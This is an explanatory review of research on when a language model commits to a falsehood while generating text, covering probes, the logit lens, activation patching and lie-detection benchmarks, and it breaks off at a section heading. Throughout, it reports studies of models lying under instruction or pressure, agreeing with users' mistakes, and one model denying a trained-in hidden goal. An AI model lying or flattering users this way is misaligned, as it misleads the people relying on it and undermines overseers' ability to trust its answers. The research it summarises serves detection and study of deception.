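# When a language model commits to a falsehood during generation

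## What does it mean for a language model to commit to a falsehood?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer in small pieces, and some of its answers are false. Often the model lacks the right information. In other cases, it writes a falsehood even though the correct fact is in the conversation or the same model gives that fact when asked in a neutral setting.

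A language model generates its answer piece by piece, so there should be a point after which an answer that could have come out true is very unlikely to. A monitor that recognised this point early enough could stop a false answer before anyone read it. Researchers often call this the moment when the model commits, but they have measured several different things under that name, and these need not coincide. An observer may be able to predict the final answer while the model is still revising it, and an outside intervention may still easily change an answer that the model has stopped revising.

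### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, gives an example with four candidate tokens, where scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text. The process repeats with the lengthened text as input, so an answer of 40 tokens takes 40 rounds.

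In each round, the model represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones. The vector at a given token position and layer is called a hidden state. The model computes the scores for the next token from the hidden state at the last position in the top layer.

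The hidden states form a grid, with token positions along one axis and layers along the other. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 32 layers, so a 40-token answer fills 1,280 cells, each holding a vector of 4,096 numbers.

"When does the model commit?" can therefore mean at which token the falsehood becomes settled, or at which layer, during the computation of a single token, the false continuation overtakes the true one. Tokens and layers are not interchangeable here, because a hidden state can draw on earlier positions only from layers below its own. What the model computes in its upper layers at one position can reach the bottom layers at the next position only through the chosen token.

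### Where chance enters

A decoder can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable tokens. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, doubling the temperature cuts the leading token's probability from 64% to 45%, and halving the temperature raises it to 87%. Randomness enters only when the decoder draws a token, because the layers compute the same hidden states whenever the weights and tokens are the same.

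Two runs with identical text so far are therefore in the same state, however differently they end. For example, in a guessing game from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two open models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript, so no run could hold a secret choice that another lacked. When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. When the context did name a secret option, they put about 99.9% of their answer probability on it.

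The same reasoning applies to lies. Suppose two runs share their first 20 tokens, then one lies and the other tells the truth. At token 20, the lie was not yet settled in either run. The shared state contained only a probability of lying, which may have been high.

On real hardware, the same prompt can produce different text even under greedy decoding, because graphics processors round numbers differently depending on how many requests they process together (the batch size). Khatri (2026) measured this effect in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*. In a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases, and the two runs had diverged by token 20 in 25% of cases. In a 32-bit format, no runs diverged. Rounding affected classifiers that read the hidden states mainly when it changed the text. Their classifications changed in about 0.1% of cases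 where the text still matched and in 12.9% where it had diverged.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as truth or lying, from a model's hidden states. The most common type, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. In effect, this measures how far the hidden state lies along one direction. If true statements fall towards one end and false ones towards the other, researchers call it a truth direction. A simple way to find one is to subtract the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this method on Meta's Llama 2 models in *The Geometry of Truth*.

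*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to show one way such a direction could arise in a program that predicts text. In the model's training data, true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, so telling them apart helps the model predict what comes next.

The meaning of a probe's result depends on where the probe is applied. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) takes hidden states at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. A signal at the end of the prompt may predict an error before the model generates it, while one at the end of the answer shows only that the model's representation of its finished text reflects whether that text is faithful. Applying a probe at every token in between, or at every layer, gives a series of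 scores called a probe trajectory.

Probes are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 may still raise many false alarms if lies are rare. A high value also does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

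Researchers test whether a model's output depends on particular hidden states by changing those states and checking whether the output changes. Steering adds a chosen vector, such as the truth direction, to the hidden states during generation. Activation patching replaces the hidden state in a cell with one from another run. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the statement that Chicago is in Canada, then swapped in, one cell at a time, hidden states from a run in which the city was Toronto. If a swap moved the model's output towards "TRUE", that cell held something the output depended on.

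### Lies, instructed lies and honest mistakes

Suppose a hotel's booking assistant writes "The lift is working" when the lift is broken. If the model has not learned or read anything to the contrary, this is an honest mistake, which many papers call a hallucination. If a maintenance notice about the lift is in the model's context and the prompt stresses that the hotel needs bookings, the statement is a lie, meaning a false statement by a model that elsewhere shows it has the correct information. If the prompt instructs the model to say that the lift works, the statement is an instructed lie. Because the sentence is the same in all three cases, a reader cannot distinguish them from the output alone.

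The distinction depends on what the model represents as true, so researchers need a way to establish that. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's statement under pressure with its belief, meaning the answer it gives when asked about the same fact several times without pressure. If these answers disagree, the benchmark records no belief. It counts a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie and a belief that contradicts the facts as an inaccuracy.

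*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts other evidence too. The context may state the fact outright, or training may have instilled it in the model. In the paper's most telling case, two models both deny having the same hidden goal. Training gave the goal to only one of them, so that model's denial is a lie and the other's is honest, although the visible text is the same.

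These checks often fail in practice. Cooney and Africa (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that models that researchers had trained to lie in order to test lie detectors often could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said. Earlier detection results on such models, good or bad, are therefore hard to interpret.

Prompts can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) studies both explicit instructions to mislead and roles that merely reward it, such as a salesperson who must sell at any cost. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that a model playing a deceptive character on request is deceiving anyone in the sense that matters for safety. They also show that a prompt can appear to change what the model takes to be true, in which case the resulting "lie" is better described as honest. Instructed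 lies are also less useful for studying when a model commits to a falsehood, because the prompt may determine the lie before the first token of the answer.

Some falsehoods arise by chance during sampling. Shkolnikov put a factual record into the context, asked a yes-or-no question about it, and measured which answer the model favoured before sampling. The model sometimes gave the false answer even when it had favoured the true one. In the states where the sampler could still select the false answer, about one response in five was false. These states were a minority, 123 of 480 for one model and 31 of 480 for the other. When a falsehood arises this way, the model did not commit to it before sampling.

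### Predictable, stable, hard to reverse

In the weakest sense, a model is committed to a falsehood when someone who reads its hidden states, or perhaps only the prompt, can predict a false answer better than chance. Whether they can do so depends on the information they have as much as on the model. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, warn that a probe that seems to read the final answer may be detecting whatever word the model is about to write.

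In a stricter sense, a model commits when its own preference stops changing. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with two possible answers and computes, at each token, how probable the model makes each answer as a continuation. The answer onset is the first token at which a reader could tell what the answer is. The commitment time is the first token at which the eventual answer is ahead by a set margin and after which it stays ahead until onset. The number of tokens between the two is called the lead. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar rule to correct answers: if a wrong answer appears later, the model does not count as having committed before it. Commitment in this sense can be identified only in hindsight, since at token 20 nobody can know that the preference will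 not flip at token 25.

In the strongest sense, a model has committed to a falsehood when the outcome is hard to reverse, which only an intervention can test. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located the sentence in a model's written reasoning at which its confidence in an answer jumps most. They altered 20% of the numbers in the reasoning on competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after that sentence, and in 61% when the model had only the reasoning up to that sentence, with altered numbers in that portion.

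Whether an answer resists change always depends on the intervention. An answer that withstands altered numbers might change under steering, and one that withstands weak steering might change under a stronger vector. Both studies concern ordinary questions, not lies. Their definitions also apply to lies, but their numerical results may not.

An invented example shows how far apart the dates can be. The hotel's assistant has the maintenance notice in its context, a guest asks about the lift, and the model replies: "Thank you for asking. Many of our guests travel with heavy luggage, and we want every arrival to be easy. The building has five floors. The lift is working, so you can go up." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the reply has 40 tokens and the answer onset is token 33, "working". Suppose researchers take three measurements as the model generates the reply.

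| Token | Text at that token | Probe's forecast of a false answer | Answer the model favours at that point | Continuations that a fixed steering vector makes honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | asking | 55% | true | 90% |
| 9 | guests | 80% | true | 90% |
| 14 | , | 80% | false | 85% |
| 18 | every | 85% | true | 85% |
| 21 | be | 90% | false | 70% |
| 29 | . | 95% | false | 55% |
| 31 | lift | 95% | false | 10% |

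The lie is predictable from token 9, if a forecast of 80% counts as predictable. The probe has learned that replies that open with the comfort of guests tend to end in reassurance, although the model would still admit the fault if it had to answer at that point. The model's preference wavers, then stays with the false answer from token 21. Steering still works in most continuations until token 31. The lead is therefore 24, 12 or 2 tokens, depending on whether commitment means that the lie is predictable, that the preference has settled, or that steering no longer works.

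Someone building an alarm would use the 24, while someone asking how late a correction can arrive would use the 2. The numbers also depend on the thresholds. If the researchers had required a forecast of 90%, the lie would have become predictable only at token 21. The order can vary too. If a prompt strongly favors one answer, every nudge could fail to change that answer while the momentary preference is still fluctuating.

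### From scoring statements to dating decisions

Most of the early work, from about 2022 to 2024, could not have produced such a table, because it scored finished statements. Researchers fed a model sentences that were already true or false and trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, explain that they used the last token because information flows only forwards, so no earlier token can reflect the whole sentence. They also found that probes of this kind failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that the probes had learned something other than truth. Even a probe without that fault could not have shown when a model chose a falsehood, because somebody else had written the sentences.

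In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) argue that labeling a completed output doesn't show when the model became committed to deception. They fix the model's reasoning up to a given sentence, generate many continuations and count how many are deceptive. They call a sentence a commitment juncture if the rate of deception changes sharply after it. Their scenarios never ask the model to deceive, so the outcome can still be open when the reasoning starts. Zhang and colleagues track the model's preference token by token rather than sentence by sentence, but on arithmetic questions where the model has no reason to lie.

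## How does a truth signal change from layer to layer?

In the invented hotel reply, the words just before the falsehood are "The lift is". To choose the next token, a model such as Llama-3.1-8B passes the hidden state at "is" through 32 layers, and at some layer "working" becomes a stronger candidate than "broken". Researchers study this step by holding the text fixed and comparing layers. Most of them use instructed lies with one-word answers, because the next token then determines whether the answer is true or a lie.

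### Reading a prediction before the top layer

To turn the top layer's hidden state into token scores, a model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed applying the same step to hidden states from lower layers, a technique known as the logit lens. For the hidden state *h*(ℓ) at layer ℓ, it computes

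*z*(ℓ) = *W* · norm(*h*(ℓ)) and *p*(ℓ) = softmax(*z*(ℓ)),

where *W* is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling. The result is a provisional prediction, meaning the one the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. If the lens gave "broken" 60% at layer 20 and "working" 90% at layer 32, the false continuation took the lead somewhere between the two.

The lens is least reliable in early layers. Training fits the unembedding matrix to hidden states from the top layer, and lower layers may organise the same information differently, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that early layers often produce surface-level or unrelated words. One remedy is the tuned lens, which trains a separate correction for each layer. Later layers may also overwrite a token that leads at layer 10, and information the model relies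 on may never appear as the leading token.

Probes do not have this problem, since researchers fit a new one to each layer. But high lens accuracy shows that the answer lies along a direction that the model's own output step uses, which high probe accuracy does not show. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) treats high lens accuracy as the more meaningful result.

### When the answer to an ordinary question takes the lead

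Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the lens to look for a layer where a model's prediction becomes fixed. They gave four models multiple-choice questions from four datasets and ranked the letters A to D by lens score at every layer. They defined the hard decision layer as the one where the model's final answer makes its largest average jump up this ranking. For each model, it was the same layer on at least three of the four datasets. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge.

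| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Accuracy at the top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The word "fixed" suits Qwen better than Llama. At layer 25, Qwen's eventual letter already had an average rank of 1.01 on these questions. At layer 18, Llama's eventual letter had an average rank of 1.97 on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam-style dataset, so many of its answers changed after that layer. The definition is based on the steepest change, which may not be the last, and the study did not test whether an intervention could still reverse the answer.

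The jump may also mark the point where the model translates an answer into a letter. Suppose the right answer is "a piano", listed as option C. A model could represent "piano" strongly at layer 15 without yet favouring the token "C", and a lens that tracks only the letters would make the model appear to be guessing. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they did not count other forms of the same option. Their comparison of labels fits this reading, since the jump stayed at the same layer but became less distinct when they replaced the letters with Roman numerals. In a brief test on free-form answers to mathematics problems, Qwen's leading token still settled around layer 25, though less clearly.

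A model can also favour one answer in its intermediate layers and then give another. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested 18 language models on questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is the larger city. At each layer, they subtracted the log probability of the wrong answer from that of the right one. Their "change of mind" score is the wrong answer's largest lead at any layer minus any lead it still has at the final layer. With a largest lead of 2, the score is 2 if the right answer is ahead at the final layer, and 1.5 if the wrong answer still leads by 0.5. A second measure, "time to decision", is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead.

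Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer than for those without one, but the change-of-mind score did not follow this pattern on logic puzzles or questions about gender stereotypes. On the questions about capitals, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting city in its intermediate layers and the correct one later. The small GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 the correct one.

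These measures also helped predict how people handle the same questions. Hu and colleagues recorded people's accuracy, response times and keystrokes, including backspaces, and used existing data on how people moved a mouse while sorting animals into categories. In many cases, adding a layer-by-layer measure to the model's final output improved the predictions. However, many pairs of model and human measures were almost unrelated, and larger models were not always better predictors.

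A false answer's lead in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has committed to it in any sense. A monitor that raised an alarm as soon as "Chicago" was ahead would flag answers that end up correct.

### Probing instructed lies

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) had models judge simple statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", as "True" or "False". One prompt told them to answer honestly, another told them to deceive, and a neutral one didn't mention honesty. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Gemma-2-9B fell from 98% to 16%, but Mistral-7B still judged 92% correctly when told to deceive.

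The researchers then trained probes at every layer, on the hidden state just before the answer, to predict the word the model was about to give. Under all three prompts, accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. Probes can therefore predict the answer by about halfway through the layers.

They also compared the prompts using sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a long list of features, few of them active at once. The features under the honest and neutral prompts were similar in every layer. Those under the deceptive prompt diverged sharply from the other two between layers 10 and 16 of Llama, including on varied statements where simpler plots showed no separation between true and false.

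Long and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the fact and that later layers switch which token ranks highest. Their probes cannot establish this, as they partly acknowledge, because they ran no interventions. Also, when a model lies about a true-or-false statement, its answer is the opposite of the fact, so a probe that detects only the fact can predict the lie perfectly by reversing its output. High accuracy at layer 14 could mean that the model has already prepared the lie, or only that it has computed whether a statement such as "Tokyo is in Japan" is true.

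Probe accuracy follows a similar curve for longer lies. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models from the Qwen family, including versions distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes on the last token of each argument. Accuracy was near chance in early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly. Peak accuracy was below 70% in the smallest models, about 80% in the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and about 90% in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

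The information lay in more than one direction. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe, deleted the direction it used and trained another. In the larger models, they could do this tens of times, and in some nearly a hundred, before the probes' accuracy fell to chance.

Because these probes read the end of a finished argument, however, the peak does not show which layers decided to write it.

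### The template tokens before the answer

Before a chat model begins its answer, the software inserts a few template tokens after the question: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant" and a marker that closes the header. *Can LLMs Lie?* finds that much of the computation behind an instructed lie happens at these tokens, even though they are the same in every conversation.

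In the paper's main example, Llama-3.1-8B is told to lie about the capital of Australia. At the question mark, the lens shows the true answer, "Canberra", with high confidence in the late layers. Two tokens later, at the marker that opens the header, it shows a less certain mixture of false answers, including "Sydney" and "Perth". In both places, the top layer then switches to predicting the next template token. At the last position before the answer, the model settles on "Melbourne". The paper calls this rehearsal, but it also happens when the model answers honestly, so it is not in itself a sign of lying.

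The stronger evidence comes from disabling parts of the computation. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The researchers set the feed-forward output at the template tokens to zero, five layers at a time. Doing this within roughly layers 1 to 15 weakened the model's ability to lie and often made it tell the truth instead. The same intervention affected honest answers much less.

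Blocking attention gave more specific locations:

- The template tokens draw on the subject of the question, such as "Australia", at around layer 10.
- They draw on the words that ask for a lie at around layers 11 and 12.
- The last position draws on the template tokens at around layer 13.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a comparable process took place later, between layers 13 and 23.

These depths suggest that the city names the lens shows at the template tokens in late layers are largely a by-product. The top layer's prediction at those tokens cannot affect the text, since the software supplies the next token whatever the model predicts. The last position mostly gets the information for the lie from the template tokens around layer 13. The feed-forward results are less precise, because the largest drop in lying came from a window around layer 2, well before the model combines the subject with the request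 to lie.

The paper also measures a "lying signal", which is how far each hidden state falls along a direction that separates lying runs from honest ones. In its example, the signal is weak up to layer 10, highly variable from 10 to 15, and strong and steady from 15 to about 30. The signal is strongest after the layers that mattered most in the attention experiments. The researchers suggest that the middle layers produce a rough version of the lie and the later layers refine it, but they note that this pattern needs testing on many more prompts.

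### Is the fact kept, or is the lie assembled in the middle?

When a model lies, it might work out the fact, keep it, and switch the output word only in the late layers. Alternatively, the middle layers might assemble the lie and the later layers put it into words. A probe that predicts only the final answer cannot distinguish these explanations, because the fact and the lie are exact opposites. Researchers need to compare how a model represents the same fact when it lies and when it is honest.

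In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the direction from false statements to true ones at each layer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, once under an honest prompt and once under an instruction to lie. In the layers where true and false first separate, the two directions are roughly parallel, so the model represents the fact in much the same way in both conditions. From the middle layers on, the lying direction turns away from the honest one, becoming perpendicular to it and then nearly opposite. The pattern held for many of the 156 wordings of the instruction to lie that they tested. It also appeared when they told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

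This supports the late-switch account in that the fact comes first, but goes against it in that the change begins in the middle layers and builds up gradually. Yang and colleagues found the same rotation when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view, so the rotation is not specific to dishonesty. It seems to happen whenever a model works out one thing and must report its opposite.

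A near-reversal in the top layers does not establish that the lie has replaced the fact. Jayabahu (2026) shows why in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In his experiment, the prompt gives Gemma-2-9B a secret value, 0 or 1. He trained the model by rewarding it for reporting the value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, until it lied to the rival every time. He then fitted two probes to detect the true value at each layer, one using only conversations with the ally and the other using conversations with both.

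The probe fitted only on conversations with the ally was tested on conversations with the rival. It worked perfectly in some earlier layers, but began to fail in later ones, and its AUROC was 0.006 at the top layer, meaning it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. The probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states from layer 4 to the top layer.

This happens because the true value and the required answer are always the same in conversations with an ally. A probe fitted only on those conversations may detect either one, and its training data can't show which. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. When the two differ, a probe that detects the answer looks like a truth probe with its output reversed. Similarly, the directions that Yang and colleagues measured could come to reflect the answer in later layers while the fact remained readable along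 another direction.

Jayabahu's prompt states the secret value, so the second probe may only be detecting a copy of the input. In a version where the model had to infer the value, the corresponding probe stayed at chance through layer 16, and none of the models lied reliably. The experiment shows that a fact can remain in the hidden states up to the last layer, but it doesn't show that the model still uses the fact there, or that facts recalled from training remain in the same way.

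He also found that fitting a new probe for each condition can make the signal appear to change. Across 14 wordings of an instruction to deceive, newly fitted probes on Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Layer-by-layer curves could have a similar problem, since each point comes from a different probe.

There is evidence of a late switch when models copy errors from their prompt rather than follow an instruction to lie. *Overthinking the Truth* gave models prompts containing wrongly answered examples, which the models tended to imitate. With these prompts, predictions read from intermediate layers were more accurate than the final output, so the last layers reduced accuracy.

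*Rift* (2026) applied the logit lens to GPT-2's intermediate layers during instructed lies and found the true answer in only 5% to 15% of cases. This counts against the idea that the model has the true word ready and suppresses it just before output. But the result could equally reflect the weakness of the lens, and the paper notes that GPT-2's intermediate layers decode poorly.

An older study of a much larger model points to the middle layers. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) measured how strongly each layer's attention output pushed an 80-layer Llama 2 model towards "True" or "False". Layers before 40 contributed little or nothing, and most of the effect came from layers 45 to 75. The paper concludes that the model probably prepares the lie before layer 40 and that the later layers mainly write out the response. Yang and colleagues found a similar location with activation patching, tracing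 most of the effect of a lying prompt to a handful of middle-layer attention heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) finds that the heads behind instructed lying overlap with those behind agreeing with a user's mistakes.

The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. The fact appears first and can remain readable, while the computation that makes the answer false happens largely in the middle layers. Long and colleagues also place the handling of the instruction in the middle of the network, even though they describe the switch as late. For instructed lies, the evidence does not support the idea that the model is about to answer truthfully until its last few layers. Nearly all the evidence comes from instructed lies, which the prompt may have determined in advance, so knowing the depth at which a lie forms does little to show when the model could still have answered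 truthfully.

### Treating the path as the signal

Most of these studies read each layer separately. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) instead treat the sequence of changes between layers as the signal. For every token, they subtract the hidden state at each layer from the one at the next, which leaves only what the next layer added. They join these differences into one sequence, with all the layers of the first token followed by all the layers of the second, and so on. A small recurrent network, which processes the sequence one step at a time, then classifies the answer as correct or incorrect.

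The tests used answers from standard question-answering datasets, so they concern correctness and not lying. They mainly examined whether a classifier trained on one dataset would work on others. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, averaged 79.3% on eight other datasets, against 70.5% for a linear probe on a middle layer. Training on the yes-or-no dataset BoolQ transferred poorly with both methods, at 53.0% for the classifier and 50.6% for the linear probe.

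Removing parts of the input showed what the classifier needed. These figures are again for training on ARC-Challenge and testing elsewhere:

| Input to the classifier | Average accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|
| Changes across all layers and tokens | 79.3% |
| The same changes with their order discarded | 73.2% |
| Changes at the last token only | 73.7% |
| Changes at one middle layer only | 70.4% |
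| Unsubtracted hidden states, all layers and tokens | 83.6% |

Order and depth both helped. Subtraction did not help here, but it did when the researchers trained on another dataset, OpenBookQA. Simpler summaries of the path, such as the size of each step or how sharply the path turns, gave inconsistent results across models and datasets.

The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, while one trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%. A classifier rarely does better on an unfamiliar dataset than one trained for it, so the transfer may partly reflect how the benchmarks present their answers. The method also classifies an answer only after its last token. Damirchi and colleagues leave it to future work to find where a wrong answer's path diverges from a right one's.

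Yang and colleagues looked for such a point in lies that the model was instructed to tell. They followed individual runs through the layers along three directions, one that separates true from false statements, one that separates honest from lying runs, and one that separates successful from failed attempts to lie. In their examples from Llama-3.1-8B, the paths start close together and diverge from around layer 9, near where the rotation starts in the averaged data. Similar patterns appeared when the model was not told to lie but played a salesperson with an incentive to overstate a product's quality.

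Part of this divergence is unavoidable, because honest and lying runs have different prompts, and layer 9 may be where that difference first reaches the final token. Comparing successful and failed lies under the same instruction is a better test of commitment, since only the outcome differs. But the researchers used those outcomes to define one of the three directions, so a separation along it does not by itself show that someone could predict whether the model will lie from layer 9 of a new run.

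## How does a truth signal change from one token to the next?

The text grows with each token, so the claim that a truth probe is supposed to classify also changes, unlike in a comparison across layers, where the text stays the same. "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" is true, and the same sentence with "smallest" is false, but the fragment "The blue whale is the" is neither. A linear probe still gives the fragment a score, because it applies the same weights to any hidden state.

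### What a probe could be reading at each word

| Text so far | Status of the claim | What a score could reflect, apart from noise |
|---|---|---|
| The | No claim | The prompt, including any instruction to lie |
| The blue whale | A subject, but no claim about it | Whether the model has information about blue whales |
| The blue whale is the | An unfinished claim | The ending the model expects, or an intention to end the sentence falsely |
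| The blue whale is the largest | Open: "mammal" would make it true, "fish" false | How well "largest" goes with blue whales |
| The blue whale is the largest mammal | Nearly complete, though "in the Alps" could still spoil it | Whether the claim agrees with what the model has learned |
| The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. | Complete | The truth of the claim, or the fact that a sentence has ended |

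"Intention" here means only that the model's state already makes a false ending likely.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) shows that common probes give confident truth scores to words such as "the", "city" and "of" in a statement about a city's location, before any country appears. A score of 0.5 is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the model lacks the information, that the probe needed more training, that the sentence makes no claim (a request for the salt, for example), or that the claim is still incomplete.

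### Early work: the end of the statement

The first studies avoided the problem by measuring the truth signal only in finished statements. Marks and Tegmark had evidence for this choice. In their experiment with Chicago and Toronto, three groups of hidden states affected whether a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". The first group was over the city's name. The second was over the statement's final word and full stop, where the model could first combine the city with the country. The third was over the last position of the prompt, just before the answer.

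They then added a truth direction to the hidden states at the end of the statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. A direction found from statements about cities scored 0.85 when added to statements about Spanish words, and 0.97 when subtracted to make true statements look false. The model therefore uses the information it stores at the end of a statement, at least when it judges a sentence it didn't write.

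Marks and Tegmark preferred to examine hidden states at the full stop rather than at the final word. At the final word, the largest differences between hidden states sometimes reflected which word it was, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

A probe score could jump around a full stop just because the sentence has ended. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) finds that hidden states reorganise at the ends of sentences, with the largest changes from one token to the next coming just after the boundary. Comparing true and false statements at the same position should largely cancel this effect, but following a single statement from token to token does not. The truth direction does not depend much on the punctuation mark itself, since *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that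 changing the last token of a prompt from a colon to a full stop barely altered it, especially in later layers.

### Labelling the false words

A monitor would benefit from a probe that marks the place where an answer goes wrong. *Try training token-level probes*, a short research post, describes an attempt to build one. The author used questions with a right and a wrong answer, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London", and had one of Anthropic's Claude models label the tokens that made each wrong answer false. This gave about 100 labelled examples. The author then trained probes on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, in four ways:

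- on the average hidden state of the answer,
- on its last token,
- on every token, with all tokens in a wrong answer labelled false,
- on every token, with only the decisive words labelled false.

The probe that treated every token of a wrong answer as false did badly, as expected, because "Located on the Seine River" is the same in both answers. The probes based on the average or the last token classified answers reasonably well, but their scores were too diffuse to show where the error was. The probe trained on the decisive words responded mostly to those words, though it missed some, including errors in examples about Warsaw and Sofia. It also classified whole answers better than the averaging probe, although the two were tested on different sets.

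The experiment took a day and used a narrow dataset, and the probe did not transfer well to statements in another format. Because Claude wrote the answers, the experiment shows that Qwen's hidden states reflect a wrong word once it is in the text, but not whether they would reflect that Qwen was about to choose one.

A labeller can also mark an error too early. They see the whole sentence "The blue whale is the largest fish", but the hidden state at "largest" contains nothing about "fish". If they mark "largest" as the false word, the probe has to detect an error that has not occurred yet.

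### Letting the training find the tokens

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), does not need a label for every token. It works from labels for whole statements and searches for the tokens that carry the signal. To build a detector for true statements, it goes through four steps:

1. It treats each statement as a "bag" of hidden states, one per token. A true statement's bag must contain at least one token that signals truth, and every other bag must contain none.
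2. It fits a linear classifier under that assumption and scores every token in the true statements.
3. It keeps the tokens that score above a chosen cut-off, provided they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It relabels all other tokens as negative.
4. It fits an ordinary linear classifier to the relabelled tokens.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a second detector for false statements and a third for statements that are neither true nor false. They made the statements in this third group from invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. The method then sets a confidence threshold on held-out examples and abstains when the confidence for a statement is below it.

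The tests covered 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For one Qwen model, sAwMIL correctly classified almost all of the statements about invented words as neither true nor false, while a conventional last-token probe with a similar threshold did so for only 7% of them.

The detectors for truth and falsehood responded most often at the last two tokens. In statements about cities, the word that completed the claim gave a positive score slightly more often than the full stop. In longer medical phrases, the signal sometimes came earlier. For example, "coronary heart" is enough to judge a claim about a drug for coronary heart disease. This supports the view that the signal appears when the claim becomes complete and that later tokens carry a weaker version of it. However, the pattern is partly a product of the training method,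 because the third step never allows an early token to count as positive.

The detector for "neither" sometimes responded as early as "Staakess", even though its training discouraged this. It may be recognising an unfamiliar name rather than a claim's lack of a truth value. "The blue whale is the" contains only familiar words, and the training uses such fragments as negative examples for all three detectors. The third class therefore covers claims about which the model has no information, and an unfinished claim should ideally get a low score from every detector.

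### One sentence under two prompts

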